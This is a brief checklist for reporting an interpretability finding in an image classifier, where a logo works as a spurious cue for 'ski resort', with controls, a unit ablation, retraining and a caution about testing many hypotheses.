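| Class and output | "Ski resort", class score and predicted label |
| Layer and map | Last convolutional layer, class activation map without a ReLU, same colour scale for all photographs |
| Images inspected | 60 random photographs, with the numbers of right and wrong predictions |
| Cue and control | Logo over the upper right quarter, grey fill of equal size |
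| Effect | 130 of 200 labels changed to "ski resort" with the logo, 4 with the grey patch |
| Units | Removing unit 4 reduced the 130 changes to 4 |
| Checks | Results with random weights, another class, a second fill and a second replacement value for the unit |
| Correction | Photographs added for each class, and accuracy with and without the logo before and after retraining |
| Negative results | Other suspected cues, the tests used and the effects measured |

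The last entry, the number of hypotheses the analyst tried, is easy to leave out, but readers need it to judge the main result. If an analyst tests 20 harmless cues and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one apparent fault is 64%. A cue found after many attempts should be tested again on new photographs before anyone changes the training data.
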